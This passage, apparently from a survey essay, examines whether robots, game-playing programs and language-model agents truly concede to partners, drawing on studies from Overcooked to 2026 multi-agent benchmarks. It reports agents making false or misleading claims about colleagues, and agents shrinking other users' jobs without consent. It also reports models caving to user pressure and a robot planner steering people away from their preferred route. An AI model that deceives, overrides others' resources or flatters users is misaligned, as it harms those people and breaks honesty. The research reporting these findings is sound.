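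In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, without messages, with either a person or the program S++. The experimenters told some of them the truth about their partner and misled the others. People cooperated 46% of the time with the program and 41% with other people, but believing that the partner was a program lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points. Because people cooperated less when they knew they were playing with the program, its aspiration fell further. A lower aspiration made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation, so each side's low expectations could reinforce the other's.

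### Who can exploit whom

| System | What the machine loses by yielding | Partner never yields | Partner yields readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide robot planner | Closeness to its own path | Robot follows | Robot leads |
| Mutual adaptation model | Nothing it could still have got | Robot gives in | Robot gets its preferred strategy |
| S++ and S# | Points | Settles for less | May take more |

All of these machines eventually give way to a partner who refuses to. The entry for S++ comes from simulations of Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Against an algorithm called Bully, S++ learned to swerve every time, because that is better than crashing. Once a machine predicts with confidence that its partner will never adapt, giving in is usually its best option, so anyone who can lead it to that prediction will get their way. The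 people who stood their ground in the hallway worked this out after one task.

The machines can take advantage of people too. S++ first used a bullying strategy against a copy of itself and switched to fair strategies only when that failed, and it kept exploiting weaker algorithms that allowed it. The guide robot leads a patient who does not push back, and the table-carrying robot presses hardest on the people most willing to adapt.

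S# protects both sides best, because it can reward a partner who cooperates and punish one who doesn't. It does well with partners who will concede only if they get something in return, which is close to what mutual concession requires. The guide robot also technically fits the definition if the patient adjusts to it in turn, since the definition allows each party to adjust in either direction. But the robot gives less as the patient gives more, and few people would want a partner like that.

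S# also has the most clearly separate objective, though only because the experimenters gave it its own score. When it settled for 3 points instead of 5, only the program was worse off, and only on paper. Crandall and colleagues want such machines to represent people in dealings with others, in which case the lost points would be someone's money or time. The guide robot's path is separate from the patient's, but which side of the corridor they use matters so little that the hospital would lose very little if the robot gave way.

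### Influence presented as adaptation

More recent planners put more effort into changing what people do. Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, consider a person and a robot carrying an object past obstacles, with several gaps to choose from. The robot leads at first. It also keeps an estimate of the person's "stubbornness":

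φ = φ₀ × exp(g / η),

where φ₀ is the starting value, g is the discomfort that has built up while the pair moved in directions the person probably didn't want, and η is the person's tolerance. As φ rises, the robot gives more weight to the person's likely preferences. Once φ passes 1, the robot follows the person for the rest of the task.

If φ starts at 0.5, it reaches 1 at a discomfort of 3.5 for a person with a tolerance of 5, and at 10.4 for a person with a tolerance of 15. The more patient person has to put up with three times as much discomfort before the robot gives way.

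In one simulated case, the robot's best route went through one gap and the person preferred another. With a tolerance of 5, the person took over early and they followed the route she preferred. With a tolerance of 10.5 or 15, the robot handed over the lead later, at step 42 or 66. By then they were so far along the robot's route that the person preferred it too. This reduced the robot's own combined measure of distance and collision risk by 22% compared with following the person from the start. The only human data came from 20 people who looked at pictures and videos, so no one has yet carried a load with this robot.

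Mahmud and colleagues call this mutual adaptation and present it as a case of the robot successfully influencing the person. But when the robot began to follow her, it gave up nothing, because she now wanted to go where it was already going. She had lost the route she first preferred, perhaps without noticing.

Influence and concession can go together. People who carry a sofa upstairs push, pull and argue, and each may still give something up. Similarly, a machine can press for its own choice and still concede, as long as the person's choice stays open. If it gives way only after making that choice not worth having, it has not conceded. In the table-carrying experiment, the table stayed still during a disagreement, so a person who held out lost only time. In the simulated case, the person's route got worse with every step she tolerated.

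It also matters who decides which result is better. The 20 people tended to favour safer routes even when they were longer. Mahmud and colleagues model such choices as misjudgements of risk and distance, and assume that everyone values safety equally. But someone who judged both correctly and simply cared more about avoiding a collision could also choose the safer route. Steering her onto the shorter route would then override her preference rather than correct a mistake.

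A robot can also influence people to get information from them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that steers people towards "critical decision points", situations where people with different goals would act differently next. For example, pancakes and muffins both start with batter, so a robot that doesn't know which the person is making learns little by watching her mix it. It learns much more if it can get her to choose between a pan and a muffin tin sooner.

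The planner worked out people's goals earlier than other methods did, both in a cooking task, where the robot used the information to help, and in a game of hide-and-seek, where it used the information to catch the person sooner. Since the same technique works for a helper and an opponent, a person could find it hard to tell which one she is dealing with.

Explaining a preference would avoid some of these problems. In the table-carrying study, the robot never told people that it could see the door better from one side, although a few guessed. Someone who knew this could switch because she agreed, or refuse because she had a better reason of her own, and the robot would not have to test how long she resisted to find out whether she would switch.

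## Do agents trained to work with strangers concede or only adapt?

An agent that meets a new partner on every job has to work out during the job how that partner behaves. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) made this a formal challenge for AI researchers in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, and called it ad hoc teamwork. The challenge was to create an agent that could collaborate efficiently and robustly with teammates it had never met, on tasks they could all contribute to.

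Stone and colleagues open with the example of a cyclist who falls and is badly hurt in a foreign park. Several strangers rush over, but they have no common language, and nobody knows who has a phone or first aid training. The paper describes their goals and utilities as "perfectly aligned", since they all want only to help the victim. Someone who knows first aid and steps back for a doctor therefore gives up a role without conceding anything.

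The test that Stone and colleagues proposed rests on the same assumption. The experimenter takes a team that can do the job and replaces a randomly chosen member with the agent. After many such swaps, the better ad hoc teammate is the agent whose teams scored higher. The scores don't measure what the agent or its teammates gave up.

### Working out who the teammate is

Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, describe a common approach that works roughly like this:

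1. The designers give the agent a set of types, each of which is a model of how one kind of teammate acts.
2. The agent starts with a probability for each type, often the same for all of them, and updates these probabilities as it watches its teammate.
3. It picks the action with the highest expected score for the team. Game theorists call this a best response.

In an invented example, an agent joins a cook who is either a carrier, who brings ingredients to the pot, or a server, who takes the soup out to customers. The agent gives each type a probability of 50%. A carrier's first move is to pick up an ingredient 80% of the time, and a server's is 20% of the time. The cook picks up an onion, so the probability that she is a carrier rises to

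0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

| What the agent does | Soups if she is a carrier | Soups if she is a server | Expected soups at 50% | Expected soups at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Carries | 2 | 10 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Does some of each | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The agent begins by doing some of each job and switches to serving once it has seen the onion. If the cook then makes a move that a server makes 80% of the time and a carrier 20%, the probability that the cook is a carrier drops back to 50%, and the agent returns to doing both jobs. The agent has changed its behaviour twice, but its goal throughout has been to make as many soups as possible.

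The method depends on the quality of its list of types. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) objects that most work ignores differences between teammates of the same type. A teammate's behaviour can also be ambiguous. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, give the example of a person who leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry, perhaps because she can't lift it or because she has decided that the robot should do it. Their agent estimates what its partner can do and reuses the estimate in later tasks.

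If a person leaves a box for someone else to lift, that matters to an agent with a shared goal only for dividing up the work. An agent that returned favours would also need to know whether the person could have lifted the box, because someone who can't lift it isn't taking advantage of anyone by leaving it.

Many recent agents have no explicit list of partner types. Their designers train a neural network that has a memory to play with many partners, and it learns to infer each partner's strategy from the game so far. *ConventionPlay* (2026) notes that such an agent may score lower with a particular partner than an agent trained only for that partner, because it has to adapt during the game. That loss isn't a concession either, since it lowers the partner's score just as much.

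### Training with copies, and training with a crowd

Researchers usually test these agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and deliver it, and each delivery earns both players 20 points. In some kitchens the cooks mainly have to avoid bumping into each other, while in others they do better by splitting up the work, for example by passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them round it.

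One way to train an agent for a game is self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. Self-play has worked very well in competitive games such as Go, and Carroll and colleagues argue that this is because an opponent's mistakes help the agent. In one of their small examples, an agent that prepares for its opponent's best move expects 3 points but gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In a game with a shared score, a mistake hurts both players. An agent that plans on its partner's best move expects 8 points but gets 1 when the partner does something else.

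In the kitchen, a person is standing near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The layout makes it quickest for the person to turn round and fetch the onion while the agent serves the soup. But the person goes for a dish, as most people would. An agent that has only worked with copies of itself still acts as if she will fetch the onion, so it heads for a dish too, and nobody fills the pot.

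Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves and far worse with a program that imitated human players. Agents that had practised with a similar imitation of people did much better with that program. The same pattern appeared with real people, but it was weaker.

Because recording people is expensive, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a training method that doesn't need human recordings. The researchers first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random starting point, which was enough for the agents to develop different habits, such as passing on the left or on the right. They saved each agent at the start of its training, halfway to its final score and at the end, giving 96 partners ranging from unskilled to expert.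 They then froze these partners, so that they could no longer learn, and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them.

With a program that imitated people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent and its partner made 10.6 deliveries per game on average, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained without the unskilled earlier versions of its practice partners. In a study with 114 people, participants preferred working with the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which also scored significantly higher than the other agents, including one that had practised with an imitation of people.

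Freezing the partners also limits what the agent can learn about giving way. Strouse and colleagues wanted the agent to adapt to its partners without expecting them to adapt to it. A frozen partner can still react to what happens in the kitchen, but it never changes its habits because the agent has been accommodating or stubborn. So the agent gets little practice in the exchange that mutual concession requires.

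Those scores are now five years old. *JaxAHT* (2026) compared methods under equal computing budgets, and none was best in every task. Fictitious Co-Play was still among the three strongest, along with the newer CoMeDi and ROTATE. Building an explicit model of the partner helped mainly in Overcooked, where the players must take complementary roles. It made the agent markedly worse in a small version of the card game Hanabi.

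The best recent results with people come from varying the kitchens as well as the partners in training. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent this way and had it predict what would happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. The agent played with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than five rivals, including Fictitious Co-Play, and people rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. It also adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation, it drops its onion in the nearest pot if it can rely on a competent partner to bring another, but with a beginner it takes the onion to a pot that needs only one more, so that at least one soup gets made.

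### High scores without much teamwork

In many kitchens one cook can do everything, so two players can score well without working together. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, therefore measured how much each player relied on what the other did.

They describe every action by the facts that must hold before it and the facts it makes true. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the first makes true something that the second needs. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, for instance, the second action needs the fact "onion on counter", which the first one created. Biswas and colleagues call this *constructive interdependence* if it meets two further conditions:

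- The object ends up contributing to the goal, as the onion does if it goes into a soup that somebody delivers.
- The object doesn't go round in circles. The giver never gets it back in the same state, and the receiver hadn't already had it in that state.

They tested agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), COLE, MEP and HSP in two kitchens. In one, neither cook can make soup alone. In the other, either cook can, but passing onions over the counter saves time. They recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot. The table gives averages over the games with people.

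| Agent | Score, teamwork optional | Constructive handovers, optional | Person's offers not taken up, optional | Person's offers not taken up, teamwork required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 37% |

Where teamwork was optional, the agents ignored most of what people put down for them. Scores correlated only weakly with constructive handovers (0.19), compared with 0.81 where teamwork was required. In games between copies of the same agent, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE made about ten constructive handovers and HSP fewer than two.

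A scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter did no better. FCP and HSP accepted none of its offers, and MEP made 0.83 constructive handovers, whereas two agents both following the plan would have made 6.59.

Some of these "offers" may not have been attempts to cooperate, because the measure counts any action that could have set up a handover, and people sometimes put an onion down just to free their hands. But the scripted partner had no such reason, so the agents clearly do miss real attempts to cooperate, and they adapt less than their scores suggest.

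Reliance is also different from concession. Two cooks who both want as much soup as possible can pass onions back and forth without giving anything up. A cook can also concede without handing anything over, by standing aside to let the other through. Biswas and colleagues also added 0.3 points to the training reward for each unit of constructive interdependence. The agents learned to make more handovers, and their task scores stayed about the same. But an agent that passes an onion to earn points is still doing what is best for its own score.

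### One score for the whole team

In all these kitchens, the agent and its partner receive the same reward, which Biswas and colleagues write as R = R₁ = R₂. As in an assistance game, neither player has anything to concede. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule it follows to choose an action in each situation, but not its objective.

This holds even when the agent seems to make a sacrifice. Stone and colleagues describe a repeated game with three slot machines. A teacher knows how much each one pays on average. A learner doesn't, and can reach only the two worse machines. The teacher may play one of those two to show the learner what it pays, although the best machine would earn more on that turn. Like the person who made one paperclip and one staple, the teacher does this only if it raises the pair's total earnings.

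*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a training method that reduced the number of collisions per delivery in games with 40 people. Both players lose the same number of points in a collision, so stepping aside is good play rather than a concession.

The people in these experiments also have wishes that the score leaves out. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) imagine a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, although that takes many extra moves. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play ruins her plan because it has practised only with partners who make onion soup. Their HSP method, described above, adds partners with unusual tastes to the training. The agent then learns to go along with the tomato soup, but it does so because, with this partner, tomato soup earns more points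 than a spoiled pot.

Players may also care about who does which job. In an experiment in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people gradually took over more of the deliveries and left the onions to the agent, although this made no observable difference to the team's performance. Perhaps people find delivering more fun. If so, the change benefited them without any loss to the agent, because nobody had given it a preference about deliveries.

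The definition of ad hoc teamwork does leave some room for concession. Mirsky and colleagues allow teammates to have individual goals in addition to the shared one, as long as these don't conflict with the common task. Their example is a football match among strangers where a forward's contract pays a bonus for goals and a midfielder's pays one for assists. A forward who passes to a better-placed teammate would be making a real concession by giving up a chance of a bonus. But in the experiments described here, the agent has no individual goal of this kind.

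### Partners with different interests

Some theorists have dropped the shared reward. Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, study a game that two players repeat a fixed number of times. Each has payoffs that the other can't see. An AI has to join a population whose members already get on with each other, and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call such a population *socially intelligent* if it meets two conditions:

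- **Consistency.** Whatever the partner does, each member earns nearly as much as it could have earned by sticking to the best single action in hindsight.
- **Compatibility.** Any two members do nearly as well together as they would in some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Here it counts as Pareto-optimal if no other equilibrium is better for both.

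Both conditions allow for small errors. They aren't enough for an outsider to cooperate from the start, because the population may rely on arbitrary conventions, such as a sequence of opening moves that members use to tell each other what they want. So the AI first studies recordings of members playing together.

It could try to imitate them for the whole game, but the right move may depend on everything that has happened so far. With two actions each, there are 64 possible histories after three rounds and more than a million after ten. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose an "imitate-then-commit" strategy instead:

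1. The AI learns from the recordings how a member with its own preferences would play the opening rounds.
2. It plays that way for those rounds and keeps track of what both players do.
3. It works out a lottery over fixed strategies. If the partner responds as well as possible to whichever strategy comes up, the partner's expected payoff must be at least as high as in the opening rounds.
4. It draws one strategy from the lottery and sticks to it for the rest of the game.

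The last step works because the partner is consistent. A partner who keeps learning will settle on a good response to a fixed strategy, so the AI can "coerce" it (the paper's word) into an outcome that is good for the partner. The amount of data the AI needs then depends on the length of the opening, not the whole game.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues judge success by *altruistic regret*, which adds up the partner's losses and ignores the AI's:

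altruistic regret = sum over all rounds of (partner's payoff in its worst Pareto-optimal equilibrium − partner's actual payoff).

They prove that, with enough recordings, the imitate-then-commit strategy keeps expected altruistic regret close to the small errors already allowed for in the two conditions. This is a theorem about simple games, and no people took part. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) applies the same definitions to chatbots. In its hypothetical example, a team leader, Alice, spends weeks teaching an assistant to be considerate to her colleagues. The assistant stays curt and hands out work unfairly, the colleagues stop telling it about their constraints, and Alice eventually gives up on it.

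The word "worst" in the definition makes a large difference. Suppose an assistant and a colleague must each choose one of two document formats every day. Format A suits the assistant's provider, format B suits the colleague, and the day's work is wasted if they choose different formats.

| What happens | Assistant | Colleague | Altruistic regret per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
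| Always B | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| They take turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| They clash | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

"Always A" and "always B" are both Pareto-optimal equilibria, and the colleague does worse under "always A". So if the assistant insists on A every day and the colleague puts up with it, the assistant has zero altruistic regret and meets the standard without conceding anything.

The standard is this low because members of the population can count on reaching only some good equilibrium with each other, which may be the one that suits them less, and an outsider can hardly guarantee more. But the standard is even lower in the prisoner's dilemma, where the only equilibrium of a single round is for neither player to cooperate. If neither ever does, the AI has no altruistic regret, even though mutual concession would have left both better off.

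Committing can also end concessions people were already making. Suppose that in the opening rounds the assistant copies people who take turns, so the colleague averages 0.7. A lottery that gives A and B equal chances meets the condition in step 3, since half of 0.5 plus half of 0.9 is also 0.7. The assistant would then toss a coin once and insist on the winning format for the rest of the game. This is fair in expectation, but after the toss only the colleague adjusts, and if A comes up she never gets her preferred format again.

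Altruistic regret comes nearer to concession than imitate-then-commit does. An assistant that tried to push it as far below zero as possible would choose B every day, giving up 0.4 each time for the colleague. Only the assistant would be conceding, like the robot that always waits at the doorway. Because the measure leaves out the assistant's payoff, it ranks "always B" above taking turns, however much the provider loses. A measure of mutual concession would have to include how far each falls short of their own best result. When they take turns, that shortfall averages 0.2 a day for both.

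## Do language-model agents give ground to other parties?

Language-model agents, unlike agents trained on a shared game score, often work for different people, so two of them can have conflicting goals. In 2026, several research groups tested how such agents interact. Only some of the experiments required either agent to give anything up.

### Failing to help when help is free

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same software and could message its partner at any time. The two features were compatible, but adding them usually meant changing the same lines of code. The researchers then merged the two copies and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they also asked a single agent to add both features.

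Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half as often as one agent doing all the work. The other models tested were MiniMax-M2 and two versions of Qwen. Exchanging messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under constraints where agents solved three, so splitting the work does not by itself explain the agents' low success rate.

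To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent clearly said what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it weren't.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent did not do what it had promised.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents failed to exchange something important, for instance because one left a direct question unanswered.

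Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which one agent warns that its partner's plan will cause a merge conflict. The partner replies that it will add the complete section anyway, and overwrites the first agent's code.

The partner would have lost nothing by giving way, because its own feature could pass only if the merge worked. So this was a failure of coordination, not a refusal to concede. But the same weaknesses would make mutual concession very difficult. An agent can't adjust to its partner's concessions if it ignores what the partner tells it, and nobody has much reason to concede first to an agent that breaks its promises.

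A newer model had the same problem. *Relic* (2026) reports that on 47 of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 26 times alone and 13 times as a pair. The pair succeeded 28 times when it used a system of shared rules enforced by software. Across 469 tasks, pairs using the system reached 79.1%, against 59.1% for the best published result from two equal partners without it. Agents can therefore work together much better than the first results suggested, at least when software enforces shared rules.

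Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, made helping even easier. Ten agents, all copies of one model, played 20 rounds of a game with 100 pieces of information. Each agent earned revenue by completing tasks that needed four particular pieces, and it usually had to get some of them from the others. Asking for and sending information were both free, and senders kept the information they sent. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise the whole group's revenue.

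An agent could do badly here because it struggled to ask for pieces and submit tasks, or because it did not send what others asked for. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time. The table shows completed tasks as a share of what perfect play would achieve, for six of the eight models.

| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Sending automated |
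|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

o3 did nearly as well as possible when the software sent every piece that an agent asked for, but reached 15% when it only had to answer requests. It could evidently play the game but did not share enough. GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in both cases.

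The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. In the normal game, it sent pieces often enough to match about 95% of the requests it received, but it did far worse when the software made the requests. Perhaps receiving so many automatic requests changed how it behaved. If so, the middle column measures something besides willingness to help.

The agents also wrote down private thoughts before each move. Yadav and colleagues analysed 8,807 of them and concluded that the agents that shared poorly mostly did so by choice, not because they misunderstood the game. The researchers caution that the thoughts may be rationalisations.

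An agent in this game gives up nothing by sending information, so sending it is not a concession. The study is therefore evidence of failures to help, not of unwillingness to sacrifice. However, hiding how many tasks the other agents had completed helped some of the weaker sharers, perhaps because it made the game seem less like a contest. An agent that wants to come first does lose something by helping a rival. Nobody gave these agents that goal, so it would be a mislearned one, like the delivery robot's goal of keeping to the left-hand wall.

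A small bonus for each piece of information sent truthfully also got the models that shared poorly to share more, though sharing for a reward is not a concession. All eight models date from 2025, so current ones may behave quite differently.

### Two agents that want the same job

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) sets up a dispute that can end only if somebody backs down. In a simulated company, four employees leave their AI agents to staff two jobs. Bob must do one and Dan the other, and each needs one of two data scientists, Alice and Carol. The agents can read private messages showing that both women refuse to work with Bob because of harassment and sexist comments. They have instructions not to reveal anything their employees said in confidence, but Dan's agent keeps asking for reasons.

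The main experiment used seven open-weight models, whose reasoning researchers can read, with ten runs each. In 65 of the 70 runs, Alice's and Carol's agents both tried to get the job with Dan. One of them gave in in 11 of those runs. In the other 54, nobody had joined Bob by the deadline. (In the remaining five runs only one agent wanted the job with Dan, so the other had nothing to concede.)

If Alice's agent gives in, Alice has to work with a man who harassed her. The agent itself loses nothing, and Alice never told it to make that sacrifice on her behalf. A person acting for her might well hold out too, or insist on going to the manager. A result of 11 out of 65 is therefore not in itself evidence of bad behaviour, and the agents' refusal to concede is less worrying than how they refused.

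Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 41 made false claims and 66 misled people by presenting a true but irrelevant fact as their reason. The other 28 did neither, usually because they declined to explain themselves. In their reasoning traces, 20 of the 41 recognised that their claim was false before making it, and 18 of those then argued the doubt away. Carol's agent, for example, first reasoned that calling her a strong candidate for the job with Dan would contradict the evidence, but later decided that saying so was "not a lie".

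Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made false claims less often (4 and 2 agents out of 20), but their developers don't show the models' full reasoning, so researchers can't check what the agents recognised.

Some agents proposed a coin flip as a fair way to settle the matter. The two agents in dispute usually refused on procedural grounds, although their reasoning showed that they were really concerned about ending up with Bob. The flip went ahead in two runs, and in one of them the loser kept its claim anyway. A coin flip is a sensible way to decide who gives way when no compromise is possible, but only if the loser accepts the result.

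Other agents offered favours, such as help with a review in return for the better job. These offers were the closest that any of these experiments came to mutual concession, since one side would give up the job and the other some time. Across all nine models, 31 of 180 agents made such an offer. Claude Opus 5 did so most often, in 11 of 20 cases, though it mostly promised help regardless of who got the job. The other agent cited a favour among its reasons for giving way in only one run. The employees would have had to do the extra work, and none of them had agreed to it.

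In a separate set of runs, Alice and Carol had already told each other that they both wanted to avoid Bob. Alice's agent read that conversation and then messaged Carol in 105 runs. In 74 of them, it made some cooperative gesture, such as promising not to push Carol into the job. In another 26, it urged the other agent to take the job with Bob and made no such gesture. Some agents acknowledged that Carol had the same problem but reasoned that protecting Alice was their only duty.

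### One agent each, or one for everyone

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested whether users do better with their own agents or with one shared agent. They wrote 77 scenarios in which simulated users wanted more of something than was available. The agents shared an overnight computing budget, a queue for adding code changes before a deadline, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The researchers tested Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Qwen3.8 Max, though they did not test every model in every setting.

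A single agent usually did better than separate agents, even when the separate agents could message each other. The first two rows below show the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row shows the share of cases in which an urgent patient was seen in time and the patient who made room got another appointment.

| Setting | Opus 5, one for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
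|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

A single agent acting for several users doesn't have to concede anything. It decides which users lose out, much as the robot that minimised total delay decided who waited. Separate agents have to settle this by giving way to each other, and they erred by conceding both too much and too little.

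In the runs with the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, so a high total can hide that someone lost their share without agreeing to it.

Many other agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. An agent that never starts its user's work hasn't given ground to any particular party, even if its inaction might look polite.

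At the clinic, the agents were sometimes too accommodating. The calendar was full, so an urgent patient could be seen in time only if a routine appointment moved. When Opus 5 agents missed a deadline, they had often booked the urgent patient for a later day and left the routine appointment alone. In effect, they made the urgent patient give way to someone who could have waited. Stricter instructions about urgent bookings and advice on following up information raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, above that of the single agent.

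Something similar happened in the code queue, where there was not enough time to add all four users' changes. Without guidance, the agents rarely put the most valuable changes first. When the researchers told everyone the release manager's order of priority and had a lead agent drop the last change, the teams reached 97% of the best possible value. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead, as long as they knew the order. These agents can give way when a rule determines who should. This is compliance, and in this case it worked better than leaving the agents to decide among themselves.

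The group bookings posed the opposite problem, because some simulated users were trying to concede. One might ask to pay more than an equal share of a holiday rental so that the others could pay less. The single agent honoured such special requests about twice as often as the separate agents. In 65% to 77% of the team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request.

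Part of the explanation is that agents often booked without reading their messages. The agent that made the final booking nearly always had a message about the request waiting, but it had seen the message in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran failed bookings and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they reran them without that block.

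Agents also struggled with conflict in other recent tests. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that operate computers, Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate of ten models, at 23.5%. Neither *Trilemma* nor *Worse Together* included the newer GPT-6 Astra.

### Giving something up, but for whose sake?

Agents sometimes seem to make sacrifices for each other. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) discusses incidents in which OpenAI models helped other instances during training, often in ways that lowered their own chances of finishing the task. This help was not necessarily a concession. If the instances all had the same goal, helping another one succeed was a way of achieving it. They might also have expected help in return, or valued the group's success for its own sake.

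Perrault and Wilder propose to tell such motives apart by changing one condition at a time. Suppose an agent gives up credits so that another agent can have more. The experimenter can repeat the choice but tell the first agent that the other will never find out. An agent that was only hoping for a favour in return then has no reason to be generous, while one that cares about the other agent's result should behave as before. Another test is to set the two agents' goals against each other. An agent that helped a copy of itself only because they shared a goal should then stop helping.

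In one experiment, researchers put current models in a simulated world where agents earn credits and have to pay for their own upkeep. Different models cooperated for different reasons, and a model's behaviour could change dramatically when the researchers framed the task differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which compares 25 models, also finds differences between providers and between generations. So it is risky to conclude from one experiment that a model is generous or stubborn by nature.

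### Caving in to a user

Agents may often be stubborn with each other, but many models drop a position with users just because the user pushes, which researchers call sycophancy. This can look like concession, since the model moves from its own view to the user's.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how often eleven models changed their answers under pushback. They took a question the model had already answered, added one scripted line of pushback, and asked again. They also asked again without that line, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 had said all 21 times that it was acceptable to pour water on a wound to clean it. After one line of disagreement from a fairly confident user, it said this was wrong.

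Across 240 moral questions, adding a line that gave an opposing view increased the rate at which GPT-5-mini changed its answer by 38 percentage points and Sonnet 5 by 26, while Claude Opus 5's rate did not change. A line that questioned the answer without giving an opposing view affected different models, increasing the rate by only 5 points for GPT-5-mini but by 22 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Arithmetic questions make it possible to check whether a change of answer was an improvement, which separates two models that would look alike in a simple count of changed answers. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the problem and gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any new work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

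Neither model made a concession. Sonnet 4.6 found its mistake, so it lost nothing by changing its answer. A concession has to make the other party better off, and Haiku 4.5 left the user worse off by giving a wrong answer. The user may enjoy being agreed with, but if training has taught the model to seek approval, it still gave nothing up, because agreeing was the best result it could have had.

Mutual concession also depends on what the other party gives, and a user who repeats a claim more firmly has given nothing. A model that moves whenever someone pushes is exploitable in the same way as the robot that always waits at the doorway. (Matters of taste are different. If a user wants a blue cover and the model suggested green, switching to blue is ordinary compliance.)

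In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) score models on whether they change their view in response to evidence but not pressure. In their example, a manager believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the manager only demands that the model take their side, the model should keep saying that there is no proof of intent. If the manager produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the model should change its view, and refusing also counts as a failure. The model can sympathise with the manager's frustration in either case. The eight models tested tended to give in under sustained pressure, and when told to put accuracy first they became cold and dismissive.

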